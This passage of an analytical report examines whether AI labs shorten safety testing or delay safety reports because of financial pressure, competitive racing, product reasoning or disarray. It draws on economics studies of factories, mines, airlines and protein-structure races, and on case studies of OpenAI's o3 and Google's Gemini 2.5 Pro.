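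In the table below, "yes" means the motive predicts the signal, "perhaps" means it predicts the signal only in some circumstances, and "no" means it gives no particular reason to expect the signal.

| Signal | Financial pressure | Competitive racing | Product reasoning | Disarray | How something else could imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab drops expensive but quick tests | Yes | No | Perhaps | No | The update is small, or the lab has cash but too few chips |
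| Lab makes cuts outside safety too | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | A racing lab moves chips and staff to its main product |
| Lab charges early or adds advertising | Yes | No | Perhaps | No | Users are ready to pay, and serving them is costly |
| Lab tests more once money arrives | Yes | No | No | No | The money buys a lead over a rival |
| Lab drops cheap but slow reviews | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps | No | A funding round depends on an early launch |
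| Lab changes its date when a rival does | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps | No | Investors are about to compare the two labs |
| Lab tests more once a rival slips | No | Yes | No | No | Investors return to the lab, so it needs cash less |
| Lab tests large updates for longer | No | No | Yes | No | A hurried lab calls a large update small |
| Lab follows rules it wrote long before | No | No | Yes | No | A racing lab wrote loose rules to allow fast launches |
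| Lab publishes errors and inconsistencies | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | Yes | Hurry or staff cuts caused the mistakes |
| Lapse helps nobody | No | No | No | Yes | The lapse has a benefit that outsiders can't see |

Several of these signals together are worth more than any one of them, but only if they don't all come from the same cause.

### Explanations outside the four

A shortage of computing power can look like a budget cut. In mid-2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on preventing AI from disempowering humanity. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported that the team got only about 1% to 2%. Even a lab with plenty of cash can run out of chips, because data centres take time to build. If chips are the problem, expert reviews should continue, and the large tests should return when a new data centre opens, not when an investor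 pays. But a shortage alone doesn't explain why the lab chose to give the safety team so little.

A lab that keeps its safety work secret can appear to have tested less thoroughly than it did. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reviewed 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and considered why other work might stay unpublished. Competitors might use it to make their own models more capable, foreign governments might learn from it, or staff might not want to write a paper. If secrecy explains a thin report, an evaluator who signs a confidentiality agreement should find much more inside the lab than the report contains. Secrecy can itself result from racing, if the lab mainly wants to keep its methods from a rival.

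Lawyers may also advise a lab to publish less, since a plaintiff can quote a safety report in court. Kahn reports that on the day OpenAI launched GPT-5.2, a new lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to a murder-suicide. The lawsuit gave OpenAI a reason to word its documents carefully, but it is not evidence that lawyers changed them. Legal advice would leave gaps around the subjects of lawsuits, while a shortage of time would probably leave gaps throughout a report.

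Testing may take fewer days because staff have automated it. If so, they should run at least as many tests as before, and testing should be shorter before every launch, including launches that aren't close to a rival's release or a funding round. Tests that depend on people, such as a trial of whether novices can follow a model's instructions in a laboratory, should take as long as before.

Staff may also sincerely believe that the risk is low. This is a form of product reasoning, but it can apply to an update of any size, or even to an entirely new model. If they do believe it, internal messages should agree with the public statements, and the staff closest to the tests should be among the least worried. Pressure can produce sincere belief too, because people who badly want to launch may find a reassuring test result more convincing than they should.

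Finally, a lab may do too little safety work simply because other people get much of the benefit. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. When a chatbot gives bad advice, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider decides how much to spend on safety before it bargains over its fee, so it may recover only part of what a safer model is worth. For example, if $10 million of safety work is worth $15 million to the firms and the provider can recover half of that, it loses $2.5 million by doing the work.

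In Tsoy's model, which covers everyday errors rather than catastrophes, a provider with no rival and no cash crisis may still spend less on safety than would be best for the industry. If so, safety work could be limited at every launch, and a change in funding or in a rival's plans would do little to alter this.

### An experiment on racing

Many of the racing predictions depend on how people respond to a competitor. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied this with volunteers recruited online. Each volunteer played a company in a technology race against one other person. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's previous choice and position. From the fifth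 round onward, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

The player with the most steps won 100 units of money, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. In each round, players also earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to how often the player chose Unsafe. For a player who always did, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

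At the 90% level, two players who always chose Unsafe for nine rounds could each expect about 7 units, while two who always chose Safe would each get 59. Players in this group still chose Unsafe 56% of the time, the same rate as in the 60% group. The rate was 64% in the 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing early results. They had predicted in advance that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general taste for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

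The findings about rivalry come from later, exploratory analysis. Of 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people. The table shows how the odds of choosing Unsafe changed in four statistical models. The p-value is the chance of getting a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

| Statistical model | Rival chose Unsafe last round | Player was one step further behind |
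|---|---|---|
| Simple | Odds × 2.4 (p < 0.001) | Odds × 0.9 (p < 0.1) |
| With interactions | Odds × 1.9 (p = 0.001) | Odds × 1.3 (p = 0.113) |
| With interactions and first-round choice | Odds × 1.8 (p = 0.002) | Odds × 1.3 (p = 0.048) |
| Planned in advance to study taste for risk | Odds × 1.3 (p = 0.057) | Odds × 1.3 (p = 0.064) |

The rival's last move has the clearer effect. If a player would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, doubling the odds raises this to two-thirds. The effect of falling behind is much less certain, despite the paper's title. In the three models with interactions, the figures for falling behind apply only after both players have chosen Safe. In the simple model, players who were behind were if anything slightly less likely to choose Unsafe. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that laggards take more risk, and better evidence that competitors copy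 each other's risks.

Even the copying may not show that one player's choice caused the other's, because each choice also depends on everything that happened earlier in the race. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much risk people would have taken alone. Fernández Domingos and Han also note that real races involve many competitors, regulation and reputations, and that their players risked only their own earnings, while an unsafe AI model can harm other people.

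Companies differ from these players in other ways too. A lab can see when a rival launches but rarely how long the rival tested, so it has less to copy. A lab's decisions also pass through many people, any of whom might object or forget something, while each player made one clear choice per round. The game doesn't separate rivalry from money, because an Unsafe choice paid 1.4 units more than a Safe one in every round, whatever the other player did, and the prize for winning the race was cash.

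## How have researchers separated these motives in other fields?

Economists have long tried to tell from the outside whether a company held back for lack of money or for some other reason. They have studied factories, mines and airlines, and more recently scientists racing to publish. One of their best-known methods, which outsiders might easily try on an AI lab, probably measured the wrong thing.

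### When spending follows cash

A firm faces a financing constraint when outside money is unavailable or too expensive, which limits its ability to fund worthwhile investments. Accounts don't show this directly, so in 1988 Steven Fazzari, Glenn Hubbard and Bruce Petersen looked for it in how firms invest. A firm that can borrow easily should make any worthwhile investment regardless of that year's earnings, while a firm that can't borrow has to wait for the cash. The researchers sorted firms by the dividends they paid, since a firm short of money would probably keep its profits. Investment followed cash flow unusually closely in the low-dividend group, and they took this as a sign of financing constraints.

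In *Do Financing Constraints Explain Why Investment is Correlated with Cash Flow?*, Kaplan and Zingales (1995) re-examined 49 of the low-dividend firms in depth. They found reason to question a firm's ability to pay for more investment in only 15% of firm-years (a firm-year is one firm in one year). Investment followed cash flow more closely in the firms that seemed less constrained, both over the whole period and in parts of it and individual years.

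Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (2000) replied in *Investment-cash flow sensitivities are useful* that their critics' model didn't capture the approach researchers were using, and that their critics had misclassified the firms. They argued, for example, that a firm with a lot of cash may be saving it in case it can't borrow later.

Kaplan and Zingales replied in *Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities are not Valid Measures of Financing Constraints* (2000) with the example of Microsoft, which plainly had all the money it needed. In 1997 the company earned $3.5 billion, spent $0.5 billion on capital investment, had no debt and held almost $9 billion in cash. But it paid no dividends, so it would count as constrained by the reasoning of Fazzari and colleagues. From 1986 to 1997 its investment rose by 53 cents for each extra dollar of cash flow, a stronger response than in the most constrained group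 of the 1988 study. Kaplan and Zingales also cited Sean Cleary, who had found a similar pattern among more than 1,300 firms.

By their account, the two sides agreed that firms in serious financial trouble probably respond less to cash flow than healthier firms do, and disagreed about how often this matters. A simplified version of their model shows how it can happen. A firm invests until the return on its last dollar equals the cost of the last dollar it raises from outside. Let c be how quickly outside money gets dearer as the firm raises more, and r how quickly returns fall as it invests more. Out of each extra dollar of its own cash, the firm then invests

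c / (c + r)

Suppose two firms both have a c of 2. The first is so short of money that it has kept only its few best projects, where returns fall steeply from one to the next, so its r is 6 and it invests 25 cents of the extra dollar. The second has many similar projects to choose from, so its r is 2 and it invests 50 cents. With some other values of c and r, the firm that is shorter of money would invest more, so you can't tell how constrained a firm is from how strongly it responds.

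An outsider could make the same mistake about a lab that hires more testers in good quarters and fewer in bad ones, concluding that it is short of money when it may simply give every team a fixed share of revenue. A lab that can't afford safety work may already have cut its testing to a minimum, so its testing budget hardly changes with revenue. Kaplan and Zingales said they didn't know why investment follows cash flow, but they suspected that managers were too cautious, perhaps because of how firms organise themselves.

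### Metal prices and injured miners

Cash flow is hard to interpret partly because strong demand both brings in money and makes every hour of production more valuable. To separate these effects, researchers need an event that changes one without the other. They call it a natural experiment when such an event comes from outside and affects some firms but not others, much as if it had been assigned at random.

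*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) combined world prices for 16 metal commodities between 1983 and 2015 with the injury reports that US metal mines must file every quarter. No single mine can move these prices. Aluminium, for example, became cheaper around 1990 because Russia needed hard currency and sold large amounts abroad.

In their model, a higher metal price affects safety through both money and time. A mine can more easily buy safety equipment or borrow for it. But training takes working hours, and each hour away from production now means more lost revenue. A mine may also dig in more dangerous places once the metal there is worth the expense. Higher prices should therefore reduce injuries by easing cash shortages, but increase them by raising the cost of lost output.

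Charles and colleagues compared each mine with itself a year earlier. When the price of its metal rose by 1%, a mine had about 0.15% more injuries per full-time worker in the next quarter. Inspectors on routine visits found 0.13% more safety violations, and 0.05% more of the kind they blamed on high negligence by the employer. Newly hired workers explain only part of the increase, because injuries also rose among people who had worked at the mine for at least six months. Future prices had no effect on current injuries, so a shared trend is an unlikely explanation.

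The cost of lost output therefore outweighed any benefit from extra cash, but this doesn't show whether cash had a small effect or none. To find out, the researchers looked at companies that own several mines. If a company owns a gold mine and a silver mine, and only the price of silver rises, the company has more money and may pass some to the gold mine. An hour of lost gold production still costs the same, so if injuries at the gold mine then fall, the extra cash is the likely reason.

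The researchers applied this idea to 336 mines owned by 79 firms, holding the price of each mine's own metal constant. They gave more weight to another metal if the owner employed more people to mine it.

| What rises by 1% | Change in a mine's injuries |
|---|---|
| Price of the mine's own metal | +0.119% |
| Average price of the metals at the owner's other mines | −0.021% |
| The same average, counting only mines in other counties | −0.023% |
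| Price of a random metal that the owner doesn't mine | 0.000% |

The bottom two rows test other explanations. An owner might move workers between neighbouring mines when prices change, but would be less likely to move them between counties. And if metal prices affected injuries for some reason other than the owner's cash, the price of an unrelated metal should have had an effect too.

Firms with only one mine offer a further check because they depend on that mine's sales for cash. A price rise should therefore do more to relieve a cash shortage at these firms and offset more of the harm. Their injuries rose by 0.07% for each 1% increase in price, compared with 0.16% at mines in larger groups, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.058).

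Charles and colleagues could not see how much money the owners passed on, so they used the prices of the other metals as a stand-in. Those prices can show the direction of the effect but not its size per dollar, so the table does not show that the cost of lost output matters about six times as much as cash. An owner might also have sent experienced safety managers instead of money.

Fast-growing AI labs may resemble mines in a boom. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, so a delay that loses 1% of its sales now costs about twelve times as much as it did a year earlier. This gives the company a reason to hurry even though it has plenty of cash. A boom increases the dollars a lab loses in each week of delay, while a shortage of cash makes each lost dollar hurt more. New investment would relieve the shortage but would not reduce the sales lost to a delay.

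### Three shocks to company cash

Other researchers have studied cash shocks across many industries. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) described the ideal experiment, which would give extra money at random to one of two identical firms and see whether its injury rate falls. Real firms that lack money differ from others in many ways. Heavy machinery injures people, and it also makes good collateral, so firms that use it may borrow more. Bad managers may both lose money and neglect safety. Rapid growth uses up cash and brings in inexperienced workers. Injuries also cost money, so they could cause a shortage rather than result from it.

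Cohn and Wardlaw analyzed 43,721 yearly injury records from the workplaces of 2,251 American companies between 2002 and 2009. They compared each workplace only with itself over time and found that when a company's debt rose by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between companies), injuries the next year were 5.6% higher relative to the average. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this pattern disappeared in the same comparison, so it probably reflected lasting differences between workplaces.

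They then looked at three events that changed how much cash some companies had but not others. For each event, they compared the change in injuries at affected workplaces with the change at similar, unaffected workplaces. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The table shows the implied change in the injury rate for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow, as a share of the average injury rate.

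| Event | Whose cash changed | Injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Companies with foreign profits gained | 8.7% lower | Less certain when matching workplaces within the same industry |
| Credit freeze, 2007–08 | Companies with large debts falling due lost | 11.9% higher | Affected workplaces differed in industry and in earlier injury trends |
| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces of oil producers gained when prices rose | 8.4% lower | Only 150 affected workplaces, in 19 companies |

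These sizes are rough because Cohn and Wardlaw had to estimate how much money each event moved. For example, they assumed companies could not replace any of the debt that fell due during the credit freeze.

Each event alone could be explained another way. Together they are more convincing, because different companies were exposed to each one. A single hidden cause, such as bad management, would have to correlate with foreign profits in one event, debt dates in another and oil ownership in the third. Different hidden causes could still have produced the three results, but that would be quite a coincidence.

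### Lost bags before and during bankruptcy

A shortage of money may also make managers care less about the future. Phillips and Sertsios (2011), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, studied this among 21 American airlines from 1997 to 2008. They measured quality by mishandled bags per thousand passengers and by delays, leaving out accidents because these are rare. An airline's delay score was the share of its flights that arrived late multiplied by the average delay of those flights in minutes. To measure financial distress, they estimated each airline's chance of default from its debts and the movements of its share price.

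Passengers buy a ticket before they learn how the airline will treat their bags. An airline close to default can therefore save money on baggage handling now and lose customers later, in effect taking what Phillips and Sertsios call "an involuntary loan from consumers". If it collapses, its lenders bear much of the loss. But in Chapter 11, an American bankruptcy procedure, the airline keeps flying and stops most payments to creditors while it reorganises. Its managers have to persuade a judge that the business can survive, so they have more reason to keep customers.

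The data fit this account. Baggage handling and punctuality got worse as airlines approached bankruptcy, then improved once they had entered it. The airlines also cut fares when they were in financial distress, probably to win customers and cash quickly. An outsider who knew only the fares might have mistaken the cuts for ordinary competition.

Poor service can also cause financial trouble, because passengers leave. To account for this, Phillips and Sertsios used the share of an airline's assets that it could easily sell. Like rain in Koopmans's crop market, this share should affect one side of the problem (the risk of default) without directly affecting the other (baggage handling). They acknowledged that airlines that perform well may buy more such assets, but thought this unlikely to explain the results, because airlines with more of these assets were in distress more often, not less.

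The comparison between distress and bankruptcy is also hard to interpret because bankruptcy both gives managers a longer view and lets the airline stop paying interest, borrow new money and renegotiate wages. Service may have improved because the airline could afford it again. The study also covers only nine bankruptcies, at eight airlines. It gives better evidence that quality falls as default approaches than it does about why quality recovers.

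### Racing to publish a protein

The best evidence on racing comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records when teams collected their data, when they submitted the finished structure and how well the structure fits the data. Few fields have such objective measures of quality. Another of these measures is resolution, which works somewhat like the resolution of a photograph.

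Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein had looked beforehand by predicting its citations from facts scientists would have known at the start, such as the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. They compared "high-potential" proteins, at the 90th percentile of this measure, with "low-potential" ones at the 10th. Teams were about four percentage points more likely to be racing a rival for the high-potential proteins, on a base of 6%. They also finished work on them more than two months faster, and the quality of that work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

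Hill and Stein tested whether the quality gap arose because important proteins are harder to solve. When they adjusted for each protein's size, which is a good guide to difficulty, the gap shrank by only about 10%. The gap also appeared between projects by the same lead scientist, so it wasn't just a result of careless scientists choosing more important proteins. In that comparison, however, the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

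For a stronger test, they compared other teams with structural genomics groups, which are government-funded and aim to map as wide a range of proteins as possible. These groups care less about being first, and they publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other teams. If important proteins are harder to map for some hidden reason, they should be harder for these groups too. Subtracting the groups' results from those of other teams should therefore remove the effect of difficulty and leave the effect of competition.

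| High-potential compared with low-potential proteins | Other teams | Structural genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | About 2.5 months less | Nearly 2 months more | Over 4 months |
| Quality (standard deviations) | About 0.7 lower | About 0.3 lower | About 0.4 |

Subtracting the genomics groups' results increases the estimated effect on speed and reduces the estimated effect on quality. These groups spent longer on important proteins, which suggests that those proteins were somewhat harder. If the groups also raced a little, the subtraction removes some of the real effect of competition, so Hill and Stein regard 0.4 as a cautious estimate. The estimate still assumes that hidden difficulty rises equally with importance for both kinds of team, but the genomics groups tended to work on smaller, less studied proteins. The time measure also leaves out the months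 that scientists spend growing protein crystals.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they set the amount of competition themselves. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results, and 309 gave complete answers. They randomly told some that another team was almost certainly working on a very similar project, and others that probably nobody was. Those told of a rival expected to finish in 11 months on average, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned slightly less checking, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six precautions. The drop was 5% to 10% for the most substantial precautions, which were repeating key experiments and running additional ones.

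Random assignment should have made the two groups alike in every other way. But respondents may have taken a rival's presence as a sign that the project was important. In another question, Hill and Stein found that people expect more competition on projects likely to reach a top journal. Only about a tenth of those invited completed the survey, and what people say about an imagined project may differ from what they do. On the other hand, most scientists would probably rather not admit to cutting corners. More than 8,000 researchers across a wider range of fields gave broadly similar answers.

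Later versions of the same proteins in the archive closed about three-quarters of the quality gap, but improving a structure usually meant repeating the whole experiment, at a typical cost of $120,000. This bears on a common argument for releasing early, that someone can fix the problems later. Fixing them was possible here, but taking more care the first time would have been cheaper.

These results separate racing from difficulty but not from money. Credit for a discovery helps scientists win grants and promotion, so they may hurry to be first partly because they are worried about funding.

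### What the AI industry lacks

These designs needed many comparable cases, and there are few leading AI labs. The comparison of mines with the same owner involved 79 firms, and Cohn and Wardlaw questioned how far their oil result would generalise because it rested on 19 firms. Studying launches instead of labs would provide more cases, but ten launches by one lab share the same managers and investors, so they aren't ten independent tests. Launches also range from small updates to entirely new models, whereas solving one protein's structure is much like solving another's.

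AI also lacks an agreed measure of quality. The law requires mines to count injuries, and the Protein Data Bank scores every structure the same way, but AI labs mostly choose their own tests and write their own safety reports. Researchers could follow the airline study and count small, frequent failures, such as safeguards that users break within a week of launch. But a popular model would probably have more failures simply because more people would be trying to break its safeguards.

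Outside shocks in AI tend to hit all the labs together. The fall in AI shares in late 2026 made money harder to raise across the industry, and it may also have changed what each lab expected its rivals to do. Google is the closest match to the gold mine whose owner also sells silver, because its other businesses help pay for its AI lab. If advertising revenue fell and only Google shortened its tests, that would be some evidence of financial pressure. But it would be a single, imperfect case, because chatbots compete with Google's search engine for users and OpenAI has begun to sell advertisements too.

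AI has no obvious equivalent of the structural genomics groups either. It would have to be an organisation that builds models as powerful as those of the leading labs but doesn't mind being second. The survey experiment would be the easiest design to copy. Researchers could describe the same unfinished model to many lab employees, vary at random whether a rival is about to launch or cash is running low, and ask how long each person would go on testing. The answers would show what employees think they would do, although the people who set launch dates might be the least likely to reply.

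## What do shortened tests and late safety reports show?

Without natural experiments like these, people argue about AI labs one case at a time. In April 2025, critics accused OpenAI of rushing the tests of its reasoning model o3, and Google of launching Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. The critics blamed competition both times, while the companies gave ordinary product reasons.

### OpenAI's o3

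On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that testers had been getting only days to test the company's recent models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, says the newspaper spoke to eight people and that OpenAI had also cut resources for testing. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

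They also complained that OpenAI had promised to check whether fine-tuning (training a model further on specially chosen data) could make its models more useful for building biological weapons, but had apparently done so only with older, weaker models. A former technical employee said it was bad practice for OpenAI to test "checkpoints", versions of a model that staff were still changing.

OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on 15 April in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced a new version of its safety framework. It said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed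 "scalable evaluations", automated tests that could keep pace. Experts would still do slower "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measured the right things.

### Six months and a few days

The two test periods measure different things. OpenAI said it had spent more than six months testing and refining GPT-4 (SiliconANGLE, 2023), so that figure includes time spent changing the model. The "days" for o3 refer to the time certain testers had. In the o3 safety report, OpenAI (2025) described other work that began earlier, including a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities.

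| Model and period | What the period covers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, more than six months | OpenAI's testing and refining before release |
| GPT-4, up to six months | The time testers had |
| o3, days | The time testers had, according to the Financial Times |
| o3, 15 days | METR's work on earlier checkpoints |
| o3, length unknown | OpenAI's automated tests throughout training, then a final round on versions it might launch |

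The testing period for o3 would be much longer than a few days if it were counted from the first test of an early version. But testers probably did get less time than before. They could compare the two experiences directly, and OpenAI defended the faster tests instead of denying them.

Extra testing time mattered for GPT-4. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* relays an insider's account that testers found dangerous capabilities two months into their work. By 2025 OpenAI could run ready-made automated tests for known dangers on the first day. This makes a short testing period less worrying, but such tests help less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

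The complaint about checkpoints also depends on what else OpenAI tested. By OpenAI's account, METR thought that tests started after training has finished give only limited assurance, and that testing during development might be important. Testing checkpoints is therefore a good idea unless it replaces the final tests. OpenAI says it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch, although METR spent its 15 days testing earlier checkpoints.

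### Does automation explain the shorter tests?

Faster testing doesn't always mean that a lab should stop sooner. In the earlier example, another week of testing was worth 12/t million dollars after t weeks, and a lab with a delay cost of $2 million a week stopped after six. Suppose automation makes its testing three times as fast. After two weeks, the lab has done what used to take six. But each further week now covers what used to take three, so another week is still worth about $6 million and costs $2 million. The lab should continue until week six, as before, and it will find more faults than it would have with the slower tests.

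Automation would shorten testing if the lab only wanted to complete a fixed list of tests, or if the faults ran out sooner than this formula assumes. Otherwise, a lab that stops after two weeks is acting as if delay had become three times as harmful to it. OpenAI's explanation therefore shows how better methods let it fit testing into a faster release schedule, but not why it wanted one.

### What the testers could know

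Testers know when they received a model and when their results were due, so the eight people's accounts are good evidence that testing got shorter, but weaker evidence about why. Unless they helped to set the launch date, they had to rely on what managers told them or on news about other companies, and all eight could have been repeating the same rumour. Few testers would know the terms of a funding deal, but rivals' launches are public, so they might have blamed competition from Google even if OpenAI had hurried to please investors.

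Heidecke was in a better position than the testers to know why OpenAI made the decision, but he also had more reason to defend it. His remark about balance is consistent with the testers' account, since it implies that OpenAI valued speed, but we can't tell from it whether that was because of rivals, revenue or users.

OpenAI kept some large automated tests of the kind that a lab short of cash would be expected to drop, such as 16 attempts at each of more than 100 hacking challenges. It also gave early access to METR, two other private assessors, and the American and British government institutes that test AI. OpenAI doesn't seem to have been saving money on computing, though it may have rejected other tests.

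The lack of fine-tuning tests is harder to interpret because such tests are both slow and expensive. OpenAI seems to have skipped them for o1 and o3-mini too, so rivals' actions in April 2025 can't be the whole explanation. A standing budget limit could explain the omissions, as could a settled belief that the tests weren't worth the trouble. In the o3 report, OpenAI did describe some extra training, for example to make a "helpful-only" version of the model that would answer dangerous requests. Testing that version shows what the model already knows, but not what it could do after more training in biology.

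o3 was also more than a small update. METR found that it was more capable than other public models and had improved faster than past trends suggested. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A lab that wasn't in a hurry would have had good reason to test such a model for longer, so the best defence of the shorter tests on product grounds is that testing had become faster, rather than that there was little to test.

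Before an earlier launch, that of GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI reportedly sent out party invitations before the safety team had run its tests, which suggests that it set the date first. A source said "We basically failed at the process", which could describe disorganization as well as racing. The story shows only that OpenAI was capable of working this way, not that it did so with o3.

On balance, time pressure explains the o3 tests better than a lack of money does. That pressure could have come from rivals, from revenue that depended on the launch, or from a wish to get the model to users. As with GPT-5.2, knowing the original launch date would help to decide between these, as would knowing what managers said if testers asked for more time.

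### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, and said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed to promises Google had made at the White House in July 2023, under a G7 code that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The White House promise covered every major public release more powerful than the best existing models. The Seoul promise allowed companies to withhold some details, such as sensitive commercial information, but they were supposed to share these with their home governments.

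Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". After publishing a short report on 16 April, it told Kahn and Nolan (*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025) that a detailed technical report would come "once per model family", when the final version was available to everyone. Dataconomy's *Especialistas dizem que o relatório de segurança Gemini 2.5 é muito fino* (2025) adds that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the "experimental" stage and reserves some safety findings for a separate audit.

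| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
|---|---|
| Late March | Released the model without a safety report |
| 2 April | Said that a report was forthcoming |
| 16 April | Published a six-page report with no results for dangerous capabilities |
| By 9 May | Added those results |
| Late June | Published a longer report |
| 29 August | Said that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model |

Critics thought Google applied the word "experimental" too broadly. People could already use the model through Google's websites, and Google was offering it widely to American college students. Google also called the March version a "Preview" in April, then renamed it "Experimental" in May.

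However, the rule seems to be older than this launch. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of its safety reports, has no entry for the earlier Gemini 2.0 Pro and explains that Google released that model only as an experiment. Google therefore probably didn't invent the rule to excuse Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the rule could still be loose.

### Had Google finished testing?

Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested two explanations for the thin report. Google might not have finished its tests before the launch, or even by mid-April. Or it might have finished them but adopted a policy of withholding the results until it released the model to all its users. The May version included the results while the model was still a preview, which rules out a strict policy of this kind unless Google changed its mind after the criticism.

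The wording of the reports gives some support to the idea that some tests were unfinished at launch. The April version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) lists tests under Google's safety framework among the evaluations held "prior to release". In the May version, Google dropped that phrase and described these tests separately. It also wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. Google would have had less need of those older results if it had new ones when it decided to launch. Perhaps it finished its general safety tests before the launch and its tests for dangerous capabilities afterwards, though the changes could also be simple editing.

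Google had a reason for relying on the older tests. It sets an alert level well below each capability level it considers dangerous. Suppose a score of 100 is dangerous and the alert level is 60. If the last model scored 50, Google assumes that nothing it builds before the next regular round of tests will reach 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert level for helping people carry out serious cyberattacks but did not reach the dangerous level, so the assumption held. Google then said it would test more often, and it repeated some of the hacking tests on the next version.

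This suggests product reasoning, since Google published the framework in May 2024 and revised it two months before the launch. But Google says it also tests after "exceptional capability jumps", and it was advertising a large lead over its competitors. If the lead was as large as advertised, it is unclear why the release didn't count as such a jump.

Some of the evidence is also consistent with disorganization at Google. The company promised a report on 2 April and published it two weeks later. Google's list of reports gives dates of 10 and 15 April for those on two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.0 Flash. These may be revision dates, but they suggest that staff were catching up on paperwork in the week after Nolan and Kahn's article. In May Google also revised its results for the March model. The model's improvement over Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 12.6 percentage points to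 4.3 for following instructions safely, while its reduction in unsafe answers to text requests rose from 3.6 points to 7.0. Google attributed the changes to better tests, and not all of them make the model look safer.

Bankston and others blamed a competitive rush. That would explain why Google launched the model before the report was ready, but not why the report took three more weeks, since the model was already on the market. Those weeks need another explanation, such as unfinished tests, a policy of waiting or staff who had moved on to the next model.

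In August 2025, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that they wanted Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, which would end the exception for experimental models. They also asked for a fixed timetable for safety reports, the names of all outside testers and the exact dates of their tests. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its promises, and that Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. In April it had not answered a question about this. Nolan quotes no test dates from the reply, though they would be the best evidence of whether Google launched the model before testing was finished.

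### What Google's cash rules out

Google's profits make it very unlikely that it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro to pay its bills or impress investors before a funding round. But it may have faced other financial pressures. Its managers may have wanted new revenue from the model, or feared losing search advertising to chatbots. The team that wrote safety reports may also have been understaffed, since a rich company can still give one department a small budget.

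Google is too wealthy for a lack of cash to explain an unpublished report, and the explanation would be weak even for a struggling lab. Writing a report costs very little compared with training a model, so a lab that has completed its tests can afford to describe them. A lab might save more by skipping the tests or by launching without waiting for the report.

Like Google, Meta makes large profits from advertising, and its report on Llama 4 was about as short as Google's and drew similar criticism. OpenAI, which depended on investors, published a long report on o3 that same month. Three companies are too few to show much, but the labs with the least money don't seem to have been the ones publishing short reports.

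OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because o3 and the smaller o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. But it also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published a report. That same week, OpenAI promised to publish its findings "with each frontier model release", so whether it kept that promise depended on what "frontier" meant. Google's reason had been the stage of release, while OpenAI's was the model's rank among its own products. Both reasons may have been sincere, and both allowed the company to launch without waiting for a safety report.

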